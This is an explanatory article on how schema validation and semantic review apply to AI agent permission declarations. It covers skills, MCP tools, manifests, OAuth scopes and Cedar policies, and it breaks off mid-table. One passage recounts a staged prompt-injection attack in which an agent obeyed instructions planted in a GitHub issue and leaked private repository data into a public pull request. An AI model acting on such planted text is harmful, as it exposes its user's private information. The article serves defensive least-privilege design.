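# Schema Validation and Semantic Review of AI Agent Permission Declarations

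## What agents declare and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or edit a file, to pursue a goal someone has given it. The model chooses which tools to call and in what order. Those calls can delete files or send private data to strangers, so developers of agents, and of the extensions that agents load, usually attach a *declaration*, a written statement of what the software can do, needs or may do. Most declarations are short structured texts that both people and programs can read. In *schema validation*, a program quickly checks that a declaration has the required fields, types and permitted values. In *semantic review*, a person, a model or an analysis tool judges what the declaration means and whether it is true and appropriate.

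### The kinds of declaration

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability such as filling in PDF forms. Its main file, SKILL.md, opens with a block of fields called the frontmatter. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the official format, requires the skill's author to supply a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The author may add a licence, a note on the environment the skill needs, free-form metadata and a field called `allowed-tools`. At startup the agent's software loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece, and the model uses these to decide whether a skill suits the task. The full text of SKILL.md enters the model's context only after the model chooses the skill. The client, the application the agent runs in, reads `allowed-tools`, a list of tools that are "pre-approved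 to run". The *Specification* gives the example `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, which covers `git` and `jq` shell commands and reading files. The field is experimental, and support for it varies between products.

The user may read the description too when deciding whether to install the skill. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, treat installation as a standing authorization, because an installed skill stays in effect until the user removes it, whereas a prompt covers a single request. Much of what a skill authorizes is also written in ordinary prose, so the agent may act differently each time it runs the same skill. In their example, a helper script only lists files that nobody has updated for a year, but the skill's instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. Someone who reviews only the script will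 find nothing wrong. A marketplace can scan a skill's whole folder before listing it. The scanner that Wen and colleagues used in class looks for settings such as `always: true`, which lets a skill act without asking for consent before each action.

An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside systems. The server's developer writes a definition for each tool. In the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema (the parameters the tool expects and their types). It may also include optional fields such as annotations, which describe how the tool behaves. The sample definition for Ruby programmers in *Tools*, for instance, sets its read-only hint to true and its destructive hint to false.

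The client fetches these definitions from the server, the model picks a tool, and the client sends the call. No person has to choose the tool, so the wording of a description can directly affect what the agent does. The protocol's schema, reproduced on Docs.rs (a documentation site for the Rust language), compares the description to a "hint" to the model. According to Model Context Protocol, clients *should* make clear which tools they expose to the model and *should* ask the user to confirm operations, but neither is compulsory. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server may also change its list of tools over time, so a user who reviewed the list at installation may not have seen the tools the model is using a month later.

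Unlike the two formats above, a *permission manifest* has dedicated fields for the files an extension may open and the internet domains it may contact. *AEM Manifest Schema* documents one such format, the Agent Extension Manifest, which covers skills, MCP servers and plugins. The developer lists the path patterns the extension may read, the path patterns it may write and the domain names it may contact, and states whether it may contact raw IP addresses, run shell commands or start other processes. Every permission defaults to an empty list or to false, so an omitted permission is not requested. A command-line validator first reads the manifest, and an organisation can then check the requested permissions against its own policy file to decide whether to accept the extension. The format has no field for the login tokens or other secrets an extension relies on, although its developers plan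 to add OAuth scopes and secret requirements. This gap is considerable because, for an agent that works on someone's online account, the token may matter more than any file path.

An *agent card* describes a whole agent. Its developer writes it, and other agents, or the software that coordinates them, read it to decide whether to send the agent work. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a security framework, lists the usual contents of such cards and similar manifests: agent and model names, registered tools, system resources and other capabilities. It proposes turning these declarations into "behavior certificates". An organisation would inspect an agent, approve its behaviour and sign a certificate. Software would then load the certificate alongside the agent and enforce it, for example by allowing read-only access to certain files.

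OAuth scopes predate AI agents. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize an application to act on an online account without giving it the password. On GitHub, where many programmers keep their code in repositories, a scope is a named group of permissions that an application can request, as GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* explains. The application's developer chooses the scopes. The user sees them on an authorization form and can accept them, refuse, or grant fewer. GitHub then checks the token's scopes when the application tries to do something. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, scopes only limit the application and never let it do more than the user already could. They are also coarse. The `repo` scope grants read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, invitations and webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems).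 A developer who only needs to read source code cannot request a scope limited to that.

Declarations can be sorted by what happens after someone reads them. A *hint* informs a decision, as a tool description does when the model chooses a tool. A *grant* removes a confirmation step, as `allowed-tools` does in clients that support it. A *restriction*, such as an OAuth scope, blocks whatever is not listed. The three are easy to confuse because each may be just a list of names.

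### One task, two manifests

Take an agent that summarises the open issues of one code repository, an issue being a bug report or request that people post there. Suppose that its developer must supply a manifest with four fields: a sentence of purpose, a list of tools, a list of repositories, and a true-or-false value for whether the agent may run shell commands. Version A reads:

```json
{
  "purpose": "Summarise the open issues of one repository",
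  "tools": ["list_issues", "issue_read"],
  "repositories": ["example-org/website"],
  "shell": false
}
```

Version B reads:

```json
{
  "purpose": "Summarise the open issues of one repository",
  "tools": ["*"],
  "repositories": ["*"],
  "shell": false
}
```

Both versions have the right form. All four fields are present, the two lists contain text, and `shell` is set to true or false. But if the software that reads the manifest follows the convention that an asterisk means "everything", version B allows the agent to delete files and merge code in every repository the account can reach.

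Version B is close to what people do when they connect an agent to GitHub in the easiest way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) works through the same task. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub's official MCP server with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope. The user creates this token and chooses its scopes. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository open to the user. The summary requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and one repository.

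The server's documentation supports these figures, although it covers the June release and Parkinson and colleagues used the August 2026 release. GitHub (2026) lists 41 tools in the groups enabled by default, and 16 of them write: three to issues, seven to pull requests (proposed changes to code) and six to repositories. Two of the 41 look up teams and need a different scope, so a token with only the `repo` scope can use the other 39.

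The number depends on the server's settings as well as on the token. An operator can switch on a read-only mode or enable only specific tools, such as `list_issues` and `issue_read`, the pair in version A. These settings limit the tools but not the repositories, which depend on what the token can reach. GitHub lists `repo` as the required scope for both of these read-only tools, so a user with a classic token has no good way to express version A in scopes. The newer fine-grained token can be limited to reading a single repository.

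In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed what the excess authority can lead to. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue in the public repository containing instructions for any agent that read it, a technique known as prompt injection. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted text, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leak included the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs remark that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

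This was a staged demonstration by a firm that sells protection against such attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often they occur. The mechanism needs no flaw in the software. The heise online press report *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also notes that the attack used no bug in the server, which has access to private data because it works on the user's account. No one had tampered with the tools or their definitions. The agent had far more authority than the request required. Parkinson and colleagues think a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. They also explain that users don't always restrict tokens this way because the next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

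### Five questions about a declaration

A reviewer can put five questions to either version of the manifest, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Is it well formed?** Schema validation settles this, and the answer is yes for both versions.

2. **What does it permit?** The *footprint* of a declaration d, written A(d), is the set of operations that d, if honoured, lets the agent perform. Parkinson and colleagues represent a permission as an operation paired with a resource, and on that way of counting the footprint of version A has two members: `list_issues` on example-org/website and `issue_read` on the same repository. The footprint of version B contains those two and a great many more. *Policy analysis* is the computing or proving of facts about a footprint, usually by comparing it with a second, reference policy.

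3. **Is it true of the code?** Both manifests have `shell` as false. If a script that comes with the agent starts a shell anyway, the manifest is *under-declared*: it states less than the code can actually do. An *over-declared* manifest states more. Version B would be over-declared if the code contained calls to `list_issues` and `issue_read` and no others. A reviewer cannot find this out from the manifest and has to examine the code or watch it run.

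4. **Is that authority needed?** The usual standard is *least privilege*, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. Parkinson and colleagues take it from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. A *permissive declaration* is one whose footprint is larger than the stated purpose needs, and version B is permissive by a wide margin. The verdict depends on the purpose, though. For an agent whose job was to maintain every repository in an organisation, an asterisk under `repositories` might be reasonable. A declaration can also be perfectly true of the code and still permissive, if the code really does use everything it asks for on a task that calls for much less.

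5. **Does anything enforce it?** A manifest may be a text file that no program consults once the agent is running. Parkinson and colleagues use the term *effective authority* for all the operations on resources that an agent can cause its deployment to perform at a given moment, including those it reaches through a credential or a tool server. Suppose a user installs the agent with version A, leaves GitHub's server on its default settings and supplies a classic token with the `repo` scope. If nothing applies the manifest, the agent can write to every repository that the user can write to, much as it could under version B. With version B and a fine-grained token that can only read example-org/website, it could not write to any of them.

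## What schema validation establishes

A schema is a file of rules for other files. For declarations in JSON, the bracketed text format of the two manifests above, the usual language for these rules is JSON Schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of an official internet standard, treats a schema as a grammar. The JSON documents that obey the rules of a schema S form its *valid set*, V(S). A validator is a program that takes a document d and a schema S and decides whether d is in V(S).

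A schema's author can make the set of valid documents as large or as small as they like, so readers learn little from hearing that a manifest is "valid" unless they know which schema it passed. For example, the schema `true` accepts every JSON document, and `false` rejects every one.

### Versions A and B under one schema

The four-field manifest for the issue-summarising agent could have this schema:

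```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["purpose", "tools", "repositories", "shell"],
  "properties": {
    "purpose": { "type": "string", "minLength": 20 },
    "tools": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": { "enum": ["*", "list_issues", "issue_read",
                          "delete_file", "merge_pull_request", ...] }
    },
    "repositories": {
      "type": "array",
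      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^([A-Za-z0-9-]+/[A-Za-z0-9._-]+|\\*)$"
      }
    },
    "shell": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "if":   { "properties": { "shell": { "const": true } },
            "required": ["shell"] },
  "then": { "required": ["shell_reason"] }
}
```

The dots stand for 37 more names, so that the list covers the asterisk and all 41 tools that GitHub's server enables by default.

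The `required` list names the fields that every manifest must contain, and each `type` sets whether a value is text, a list, or true or false. The `enum` (enumeration) rule requires every entry under `tools` to equal one of the listed values. The `pattern` rule uses a regular expression, a compact notation for the shape of a piece of text. This one accepts either an owner's name, a slash and a repository's name, or a single asterisk. The `^` and `$` signs make the pattern cover the whole text. Without them, JSON Schema would accept a match anywhere in the text, and "example-org/website and all the others" would pass. The `if` and `then` entries at the end require a fifth field giving the reason if `shell` is true.

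| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The document is an object | Yes | Yes |
| All four required fields are present | Yes | Yes |
| `purpose` is text of at least 20 characters | 43 characters | 43 characters |
| `tools` is a non-empty list of permitted values | `list_issues` and `issue_read` are both in the enumeration | `*` is in the enumeration |
| `repositories` is a non-empty list of entries that fit the pattern | `example-org/website` fits the owner/name form | `*` fits the alternative |
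| `shell` is true or false | False | False |
| If `shell` is true, a reason is present | Condition not met, rule skipped | Condition not met, rule skipped |
| Verdict | Accept | Accept |

The validator's result for version B is correct because two of the schema's rules explicitly allow an asterisk, which version B uses.

### The case for validation

Schema validation would catch small mistakes in version A. If the developer writes `"shell": "no"`, the type rule fails because "no" in quotation marks is text. A misspelled `list_isues` fails the enumeration. A manifest with no `shell` field fails `required`, and one that turns the shell on without giving a reason fails the conditional rule. A correct validator catches every one of these errors, including those a person reading a hundred manifests would miss.

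Slips of this kind can change what an agent may do. AgentGuard, a Python library that restricts agents, has published code that turns a manifest into permissions. The code reads a file in YAML, a format similar to JSON, and checks it against a JSON Schema. If the file fails, the code raises an error and creates no permissions object. If it passes, the code creates an object holding the agent's permitted and forbidden tools, its data sources, the network addresses it may contact, a limit on its output length, and settings for whether it may start other agents and how far it may delegate. According to AgentGuard's *Quick start*, the library applies a registered manifest before the agent's tools run.

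The schema check has to come first because AgentGuard's later steps can change the meaning of a badly typed value. AgentGuard converts the setting for outside contact with Python's `bool` function, which turns any non-empty text into true. Without an earlier type check, a developer who wrote "false" in quotation marks would switch outside contact on. The code also passes the permitted tools through Python's `list` function, which splits text into letters, so a developer who wrote `read` instead of a list would permit four tools called "r", "e", "a" and "d". A schema that requires a boolean and a list rejects both files, but only if the program runs the check. AgentGuard has another function that builds the same object without checking the data. It is meant for data that has already been validated, but a programmer can call it directly.

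A fixed form also lets software compare declarations. When one agent hands work to another, AgentGuard can combine their two manifests so that the sub-agent never gains authority. It keeps only the tools that both manifests permit, merges the two lists of forbidden tools, and takes the smaller of each numerical limit. Software can do this reliably because both manifests keep the same kind of value under the same name, which prose does not guarantee.

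Requiring a field such as `shell` also makes the developer commit to an answer that a reviewer can later compare with the code. If the field is missing, the reviewer first has to work out what its absence means, which varies between formats.

Validation also takes few resources. Dusseault and colleagues note that a validator can work without fetching anything from disk or network, and they require equal documents to get the same result regardless of spacing or field order. A marketplace can therefore check every submission on arrival, and a sceptical user can rerun the check and get the same result.

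### Type checking in Cedar

Some declarations are closer to programs than to forms. A policy in Cedar, a language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), permits or forbids a principal (such as a user or an agent) to perform an action on a resource, often under conditions such as "if the refund is under 500 dollars". A Cedar schema describes the application that the policies govern (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). It names the types of thing in the application, the attributes of each type, and the actions, with the types of principal and resource that go with each action. For each action, the validator uses the schema to work out the types of the policy's variables, then checks that every expression in the policy makes sense for those types, a process called type checking.

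Cedar's documentation gives an example with employees who have a name (text), a job level (a number) and, optionally, a number of laptops. One policy misspells the laptop attribute, tests whether the name is greater than 3, and tests whether the job level equals a piece of text. The validator reports errors for the first two. Comparing the job level with text can't crash, but the result is always false, so the validator issues a warning.

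If a Cedar policy passes validation, and the requests and data also conform to the schema, evaluating the policy will not produce a type error. JSON Schema has no equivalent guarantee. Cedar's developers proved this for a model of the validator written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then used many generated tests to confirm that the production validator behaves like the model. The only errors still possible are arithmetic overflow, references to things missing from the data, and, outside the default strict mode, malformed values such as a bad IP address.

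The guarantee matters for security because Cedar ignores a policy that fails during evaluation, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. If the failing policy was a prohibition and another policy permits the same request, Cedar allows the request. A type error can therefore widen an agent's authority without anyone noticing, and validation catches the error before the policy goes live.

A policy can pass validation and still allow nearly everything. Another example in Cedar's documentation is valid even though it lets any principal whose name is "superuser", or whose job level is above 8, perform any action on any resource. Cutler and colleagues report that a policy letting administrators do anything in a to-do-list application is also valid. Their validator can warn about a policy that evaluates to true for every combination of types, which catches some careless grants. But they say it "cannot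 answer deeper questions about policy behavior", such as whether two sets of policies allow the same requests.

AWS now uses Cedar to control agents. Its policy service for agents became generally available in March 2026 and checks each tool call at a gateway between the agent and its tools (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service automatically generates the schema from the MCP definitions of the tools behind the gateway. Each tool becomes an action, and each parameter gets a Cedar type (AWS, *Schema constraints*). In an example from AWS's *Policy create and update*, an administrator submits a policy for a tool called `nonExistentTool`, and the service rejects it because no gateway has a tool of that name.

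AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a policy that passes the schema check but allows every discount request. It permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 items, and it passes because both conditions compare numbers with numbers. A separate stage detects such policies by translating them into a mathematical formula and testing whether the formula can ever be false. By default, the service rejects a policy if either stage finds a problem, but an administrator can choose a mode in which passing the schema check is enough, and the discount policy would then take effect. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the analysis still runs in that mode. *Policy create and update* states that only the schema checks run, while *CreatePolicy* states that the analysis runs but its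 findings do not block the policy.

### The argument from inputs

These examples have a common explanation in what a validator reads. The argument goes as follows.

1. A validator's verdict depends on two inputs, the document and the schema.
2. The agent's code, its task and its deployment are not among those inputs.
3. Any of them can change while the document and the schema stay the same.
4. So the verdict stays the same too, and an "accept" cannot establish that the declaration is true of the code, needed for the task or enforced in the deployment.

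Dusseault and colleagues state the first premise almost outright when they say that a validation rule must not accept or reject on the basis of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. They allow software to check a document against outside data, but place such checks outside their standard. Their standard is still a draft, and in the July version they warn developers not to adopt it yet in place of the versions in wide use. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022) make a similar but narrower point in *JSON Schema Validation*, the specification of the widely used 2020-12 version. JSON Schema lets an author mark text as, say, an email or web address, and they caution that validators should not be expected to send an email or open a connection to find out whether the address exists. They recommend that applications do their own semantic validation. In the example, `example-org/website`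 has the shape of a repository's name, but the schema cannot establish whether that repository exists.

Schema validation only checks a declaration against a schema, but commands called "validate" often do more. UAAPS's *Validation Rules*, part of a packaging specification for agent extensions, includes a check that the programs a package relies on are present on the machine. Because this check also examines the machine, it can establish more than schema validation can.

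The second premise holds even though the manifest mentions the task in its `purpose` field, because the schema checks only that the field contains at least 20 characters of text. "Delete everything in one repository" would pass even if the manifest listed only the two read-only tools. The text is also the developer's description of what the agent is for, and a user may give the agent a different task.

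Two hypothetical extensions that both come with version A illustrate the third premise. Only one contains a script that opens a shell. Their manifests are identical, so they receive the same verdict, although `"shell": false` is true only of the extension without the script.

Changing the deployment has an equally large effect. In the worked example, the software that reads version B treats an asterisk as "everything". AgentGuard instead checks whether the requested tool's exact name is in the list of permitted tools. If a schema allowed version B's tool list, AgentGuard would permit a tool named "*" and refuse all 41 real ones. A validator using that schema would accept the same text for both products, even though it could permit every tool in one and none in the other.

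Schema validation does not prove that a manifest is true or narrow. Valid manifests might still be true or narrow more often than invalid ones, if developers who take care over form also take care over content, but that would need measurement.

The schema can also contain facts about the deployment. AWS's generated schema changes when the tools behind a gateway change, so the service may accept a policy and later reject it after someone removes a tool. The verdict then reflects the deployment to the extent that the tool definitions describe it, and the developer of the MCP server wrote those definitions. If a tool called `read_report` actually deletes reports, the generated schema will still contain an action called `read_report`, and policies that permit it will pass.

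### Stricter schemas and version C

A defender of validation has an obvious reply to the example. If the trouble with version B is the asterisk, the schema can forbid asterisks, and it can forbid shell access as well. Three changes are enough:

```
"tools":        { ... "items": { "enum": ["list_issues", "issue_read",

"delete_file", ...] } }
"repositories": { ... "items": { ... "pattern":
                                 "^[A-Za-z0-9-]+/[A-Za-z0-9._-]+$" } }
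"shell":        { "const": false }
```

The enumeration and the pattern no longer include the asterisk, and `const` allows only the value `false`. Version A passes this schema, and Version B now fails it in two places.

A schema can encode a policy, and a validator will then apply that policy to every manifest without exception. This is a good way for an organisation to enforce a decision that none of its agents may have a shell. But validation gives no reason to think the decision is right. An agent that runs a project's tests probably needs a shell, and the author of the schema ruled that out without having seen the agent.

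Designers of real formats have made different choices here. *AEM Manifest Schema* accepts either value for shell access and leaves the decision to the organisation's policy file. UAAPS lets a package pass validation even if it requests an unrestricted shell, very broad write access to files, or access to any internet host. The user must see a warning that the package may be over-privileged, but the warning must not block installation. Another designer could reasonably turn those warnings into errors. The right choice depends on what the extensions are for and how much harm a mistake would do, which designers can't learn by running more manifests through a validator.

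A ban also gives developers a reason to misreport. Suppose an extension starts a shell, and its developer wants to list it in a marketplace that uses the stricter schema. The developer can rewrite the code or change one word in the manifest. If the developer changes only the manifest, it passes validation but now understates the access it used to declare accurately.

Nor does the stricter schema keep the footprint small. *Version C* is the work of a developer who has met the ban on asterisks and complied with it to the letter:

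```
{
  "purpose": "Summarise the open issues of one repository",
  "tools": ["list_issues", "issue_read", "delete_file",
            "merge_pull_request", ...],
  "repositories": ["example-org/website", "example-org/payroll",
                   "example-org/contracts", ...],
  "shell": false
}
```

The dots stand for the other 37 tools and every other repository the account can reach. Each tool is in the enumeration, each repository matches the pattern, and `shell` is false, so version C passes validation.

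If the account can reach 30 repositories, pairing each tool with each repository gives up to 41 × 30 = 1,230 permitted operations, compared with two for version A. On the day the developer writes it, version C permits the same operations as version B. The ban has some effect later, because an asterisk also covers repositories and tools that do not exist yet, while version C stays the same until someone edits it. A human reader may also find 41 tool names more alarming than one asterisk, or may skim them.

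The schema's author could limit the length of both lists, for example with `"maxItems": 5`. Version C would then fail, but a manifest listing only `delete_file` and `merge_pull_request` would pass, although the agent needs neither tool to summarise issues. To exclude that manifest too, the author could restrict the enumeration to read-only tools or write a conditional rule listing the allowed tools for each purpose. The strictest such schema would fix every field with `const` and accept only version A.

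A validator running that last schema would guarantee a narrow footprint. In general, let R be a set of operations that someone has judged acceptable. If A(d) ⊆ R for every document d in V(S), meaning that no manifest the schema accepts permits anything outside R, then any manifest that passes stays within R. The schema without asterisks gives no useful guarantee of this kind because it accepts version C, so R would have to include deleting files in every repository. The schema that accepts only version A gives one because someone has already worked out that summarising the issues of example-org/website takes two tools and one repository, and has written those limits into the schema.

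## How broad declarations pass validation

A schema that accepts only version A suits one agent and one repository. A general format has to serve thousands of agents with different jobs, so its schema must accept a wide range of values. Some of the manifests it accepts will therefore permit far more than the agent needs. Developers can end up with such a manifest in at least eight ways without intending to deceive anyone.

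### Wildcards and coarse scopes

Version B's asterisks are the plainest case. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows on a repository, has an equivalent that GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, includes among its examples:

```yaml
permissions: write-all
```

The broad declaration passes validation because its field and value are both permitted. Every program in the workflow then has a token that can write to the repository's code, issues, packages and everything else on the permissions list.

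An entry that looks narrow can also contain a wildcard. `Bash(git:*)`, from the Agent Skills example, pre-approves every `git` command, including `git push`, which sends code to another machine. Git also lets users define aliases that run arbitrary shell commands, so a client that approves anything beginning with `git` may approve much more than version control.

A schema that bans asterisks will not catch a coarse scope, which can be just as broad as a wildcard. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, compared the access that outside build-and-test services request from different code hosts. TravisCI and CircleCI requested read-only access to code from Bitbucket and GitLab, but on GitHub such services could request nothing narrower than the `repo` scope for the same job.

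Permissions can also cover too large a unit of work. A GitHub Actions developer sets them for a whole workflow or for a job, and a job may have several steps. *Granite* (2025), which proposes finer enforcement of these permissions, counts a job as over-privileged if one of its steps has a permission that only another step needs. Suppose that one step reads the code and the next comments on an issue:

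```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

The job needs both lines, but the step that only reads code can also write to issues. To fix this, the developer would have to split the job in two, because rewording the block wouldn't help.

### Omitted fields

A developer can also give an agent broad permissions by writing nothing. GitHub Actions accepts all three of these declarations:

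| Declaration | What the workflow's token can do |
|---|---|
| `permissions: {}` | Nothing |
| `permissions:` with the single entry `issues: read` | Read issues, because naming one permission sets the others to none |
| No `permissions` field | Whatever the default allows |

When GitHub first let administrators set the token's default permissions in April 2021, the default was read and write access for all scopes (GitHub, 2021). GitHub (2023) later called this "too permissive" and made the token read-only by default for new enterprises and organisations, but left existing ones unchanged. Two organisations with identical workflow files can therefore have tokens with very different permissions because one organisation is older.

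A widely cited figure mostly reflects this default. Koishybayev and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, meaning they had read-write rather than read-only access to the repository. Only 900 workflows set the `permissions` field, and 62% of those set it to read-only. The other 446,338 make up 99.8% of the total, so the reported figure is essentially the share of workflows without the field.

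The study did not check whether each workflow needed to write. Its sample also over-represents workflows that do, because the researchers found repositories by searching for activity by the bot account that acts for workflows. Some of these workflows must have needed write access to something, though probably few needed it to everything. The search covered activity up to July 2021, only three months after GitHub's announcement, and a workflow file without the field does not show whether an administrator had already switched the default to read-only. The 99.8% is therefore good evidence that developers omit an optional permissions field, but much weaker evidence of how far the workflows' authority exceeded their needs.

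More developers now seem to use the permissions field. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no explicit permissions block in 71.2% of the workflows it analysed. It describes the default as write access to everything, which overlooks the 2023 change to that default, so some of those workflows may have had read-only tokens.

Other formats treat omissions more cautiously. If a tool's developer leaves out Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations, clients are supposed to assume that the tool may be destructive and may interact with the outside world. However, the MCP project acknowledged in March 2026 that clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

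### Misspelled and unknown fields

Suppose the four-field format gains an optional list called `blocked_tools`. A developer who wants to allow everything except deleting files and merging code writes:

```json
"tools": ["*"],
"block_tools": ["delete_file", "merge_pull_request"]
```

JSON Schema allows fields that the schema does not define, unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. The four-field schema in the previous section omits that setting, so this manifest passes. The software that runs the agent looks for `blocked_tools`, finds no such field and blocks nothing.

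When software ignores a misspelled restriction, the agent gets more authority than the developer intended, whereas ignoring a misspelled permission gives it less. GitHub's *Common Issues* has an example of the second, safer error. The coding agent Crush expects a setting called `permission`, and a developer who writes `permissions` ends up with an agent that has no tools. That developer will notice quickly, but one who misspells a block list may not notice until the agent does something the list was meant to prevent, such as deleting a file.

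*Common Issues* is part of the documentation for GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which a developer writes an agent's instructions in a Markdown file with settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow. The project also uses agents to audit its own code. On 4 November 2025, one of them posted GitHub's *Schema Consistency Analysis* (2025) as discussion 3103 in the project's repository. The analysis compared the parser's behaviour with the schemas, reported a "critical" validation gap, and recommended setting `additionalProperties` to false in all three of the project's schemas. A week earlier, another automated audit, GitHub's *Schema Consistency Check* (2025), had reported that the code silently ignored invalid permission scope names.

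The November finding may be wrong. In August 2025, GitHub merged a change that set `additionalProperties` to false throughout the main schema. Ten days after the audit, GitHub's *Repository Quality Improvement Report* (2025) described the project as strictly enforcing that rule. The discussion is closed only because the project automatically closes old discussions that its agents started.

The documentation is also inconsistent about unknown fields. In May 2026 *Common Issues* still warned that the compiler silently discards them. By September 2026 GitHub's *Error Reference* listed an "Unknown property" error for misspelled names, with a suggested correction. A developer who misspells a field today should therefore get an error, but it is unclear when that began.

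Rejecting unknown fields does not help if the schema contains a field that no code uses. GitHub's audit *Schema Consistency Check* (March 2026) found that the schema and the documentation both offered a field called `allowed-labels` for agents that update discussions, but the code for updating discussions did nothing with labels. A developer could spell the field correctly, pass validation and still get no limit on labels.

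Some formats deliberately allow unknown fields. UAAPS forbids tools from rejecting a manifest because of them, so that older software can read manifests written for a newer version. The older software may then ignore a restriction it does not recognise. A format could make an exception for restrictions and require software to stop when it finds one it does not recognise. UAAPS similarly treats a manifest that specifies an unknown dependency resolver version as a fatal error.

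### One capability that contains others

*Version D* is version A with shell access turned on, plus the reason that the schema then requires:

```json
{
  "purpose": "Summarise the open issues of one repository",
  "tools": ["list_issues", "issue_read"],
  "repositories": ["example-org/website"],
  "shell": true,
  "shell_reason": "Formats the summary"
}
```

The first schema in the previous section accepts version D, which still lists two read-only tools and one repository. But a shell can start any program that the agent's account may run. The agent can use it to read and write files, contact other machines and read environment variables, where developers often keep tokens. If one of those is a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope, the agent can delete a file in another repository without the `delete_file` tool, by sending a request directly to GitHub.

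The footprint of version D is therefore the two operations of version A plus everything the shell can reach. Under the same manifest, the shell may be able to do very little in a sealed container with no network or credentials, but nearly everything the developer can do when it runs on the developer's laptop.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence of shell access in half of them. They observed that shell access makes most of the other capabilities they measured possible. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the scanner, which no outside party has evaluated.

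Write access to code can also include control over automation. GitHub, for example, keeps workflow files in the repository they act on. Koishybayev and colleagues built a plugin that used one workflow's write access to add a second workflow, and they warn that an attacker could also change the events that start an existing one. Someone who grants permission to edit files may not realise that those files include workflows.

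### Vocabularies with no word for what matters

Pandey and colleagues describe a hypothetical skill whose script reads a local report, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service. Its frontmatter might be:

```yaml
name: report-upload
description: Uploads the weekly report to the reporting service
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)
```

The frontmatter is valid and does not mention the token. The omission may be innocent, because the Agent Skills format has no dedicated field for credentials or environment variables. A reviewer can't learn anything from it, since careful and careless authors would write the same three lines. Pandey and colleagues had to exclude credentials and environment access when they compared declarations with code, because including them would have counted a limit of the format as an author's error.

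Four proposals in the standard's repository would add fields for credentials (discussion 173), capabilities (181), required permissions (251) and the environment (367). Pandey and colleagues found all four still open on 28 August 2026. The Model Context Protocol has a similar gap, as its existing annotations have no term for private data. In March 2026 it had five open proposals for new annotations, including one for a hint about secrets and one, written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI, for a set of trust and sensitivity labels.

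A new field is useful only if authors fill it in and software acts on it. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer of the Model Context Protocol, objected that he could not tell how the annotations in an early draft of one proposal would change a client's behavior. Pandey and colleagues consider it an open question whether new fields in the skills format would change what authors declare.

For now, a skill's author could record the token under `metadata`, the free-form field. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the skills specification "heavily under-specified" and cites its advice to choose fairly unusual names in this field to avoid clashes. But this makes it likely that two authors will use different names for the same thing, and a client cannot act on a name it was not programmed to recognise.

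### Free text

The skills format also has an optional `compatibility` field, where the author of the upload skill could be more forthcoming:

```yaml
compatibility: Needs internet access and an access token
```

A validator can check that this field contains text of an acceptable length, so "Works on most systems" would also pass for the same skill. Pandey and colleagues could not use the field in their comparison because a program cannot reliably match a sentence with what a script does.

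UAAPS limits a skill description to 1,024 characters and requires it to explain what the skill does and when to use it. A program can check the length, but a reader has to check the explanation.

Version D's `shell_reason` is weaker still. The schema requires the field but sets no type for it, so an empty string or the number 7 would pass. A minimum length would exclude those two but still accept "Needed for the agent to work properly".

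Designers can replace some of a manifest's prose with structured fields. If a manifest listed credentials, a program could compare their names with the environment variables that the script reads. An agent's purpose is harder to structure because no fixed list could cover every task that people give to agents. A language model can assess the stated purpose, but this is semantic review rather than schema validation.

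### Combinations

Suppose a user installs three extensions, each with a short and valid manifest, and the repository in version A is public:

| Extension | Declared tools | What it gives the session |
|---|---|---|
| The issue summariser, version A | `list_issues`, `issue_read` | Text that strangers wrote |
| A mail reader | `search_emails` | Private data |
| A messaging tool | `send_message` | A way to send data out |

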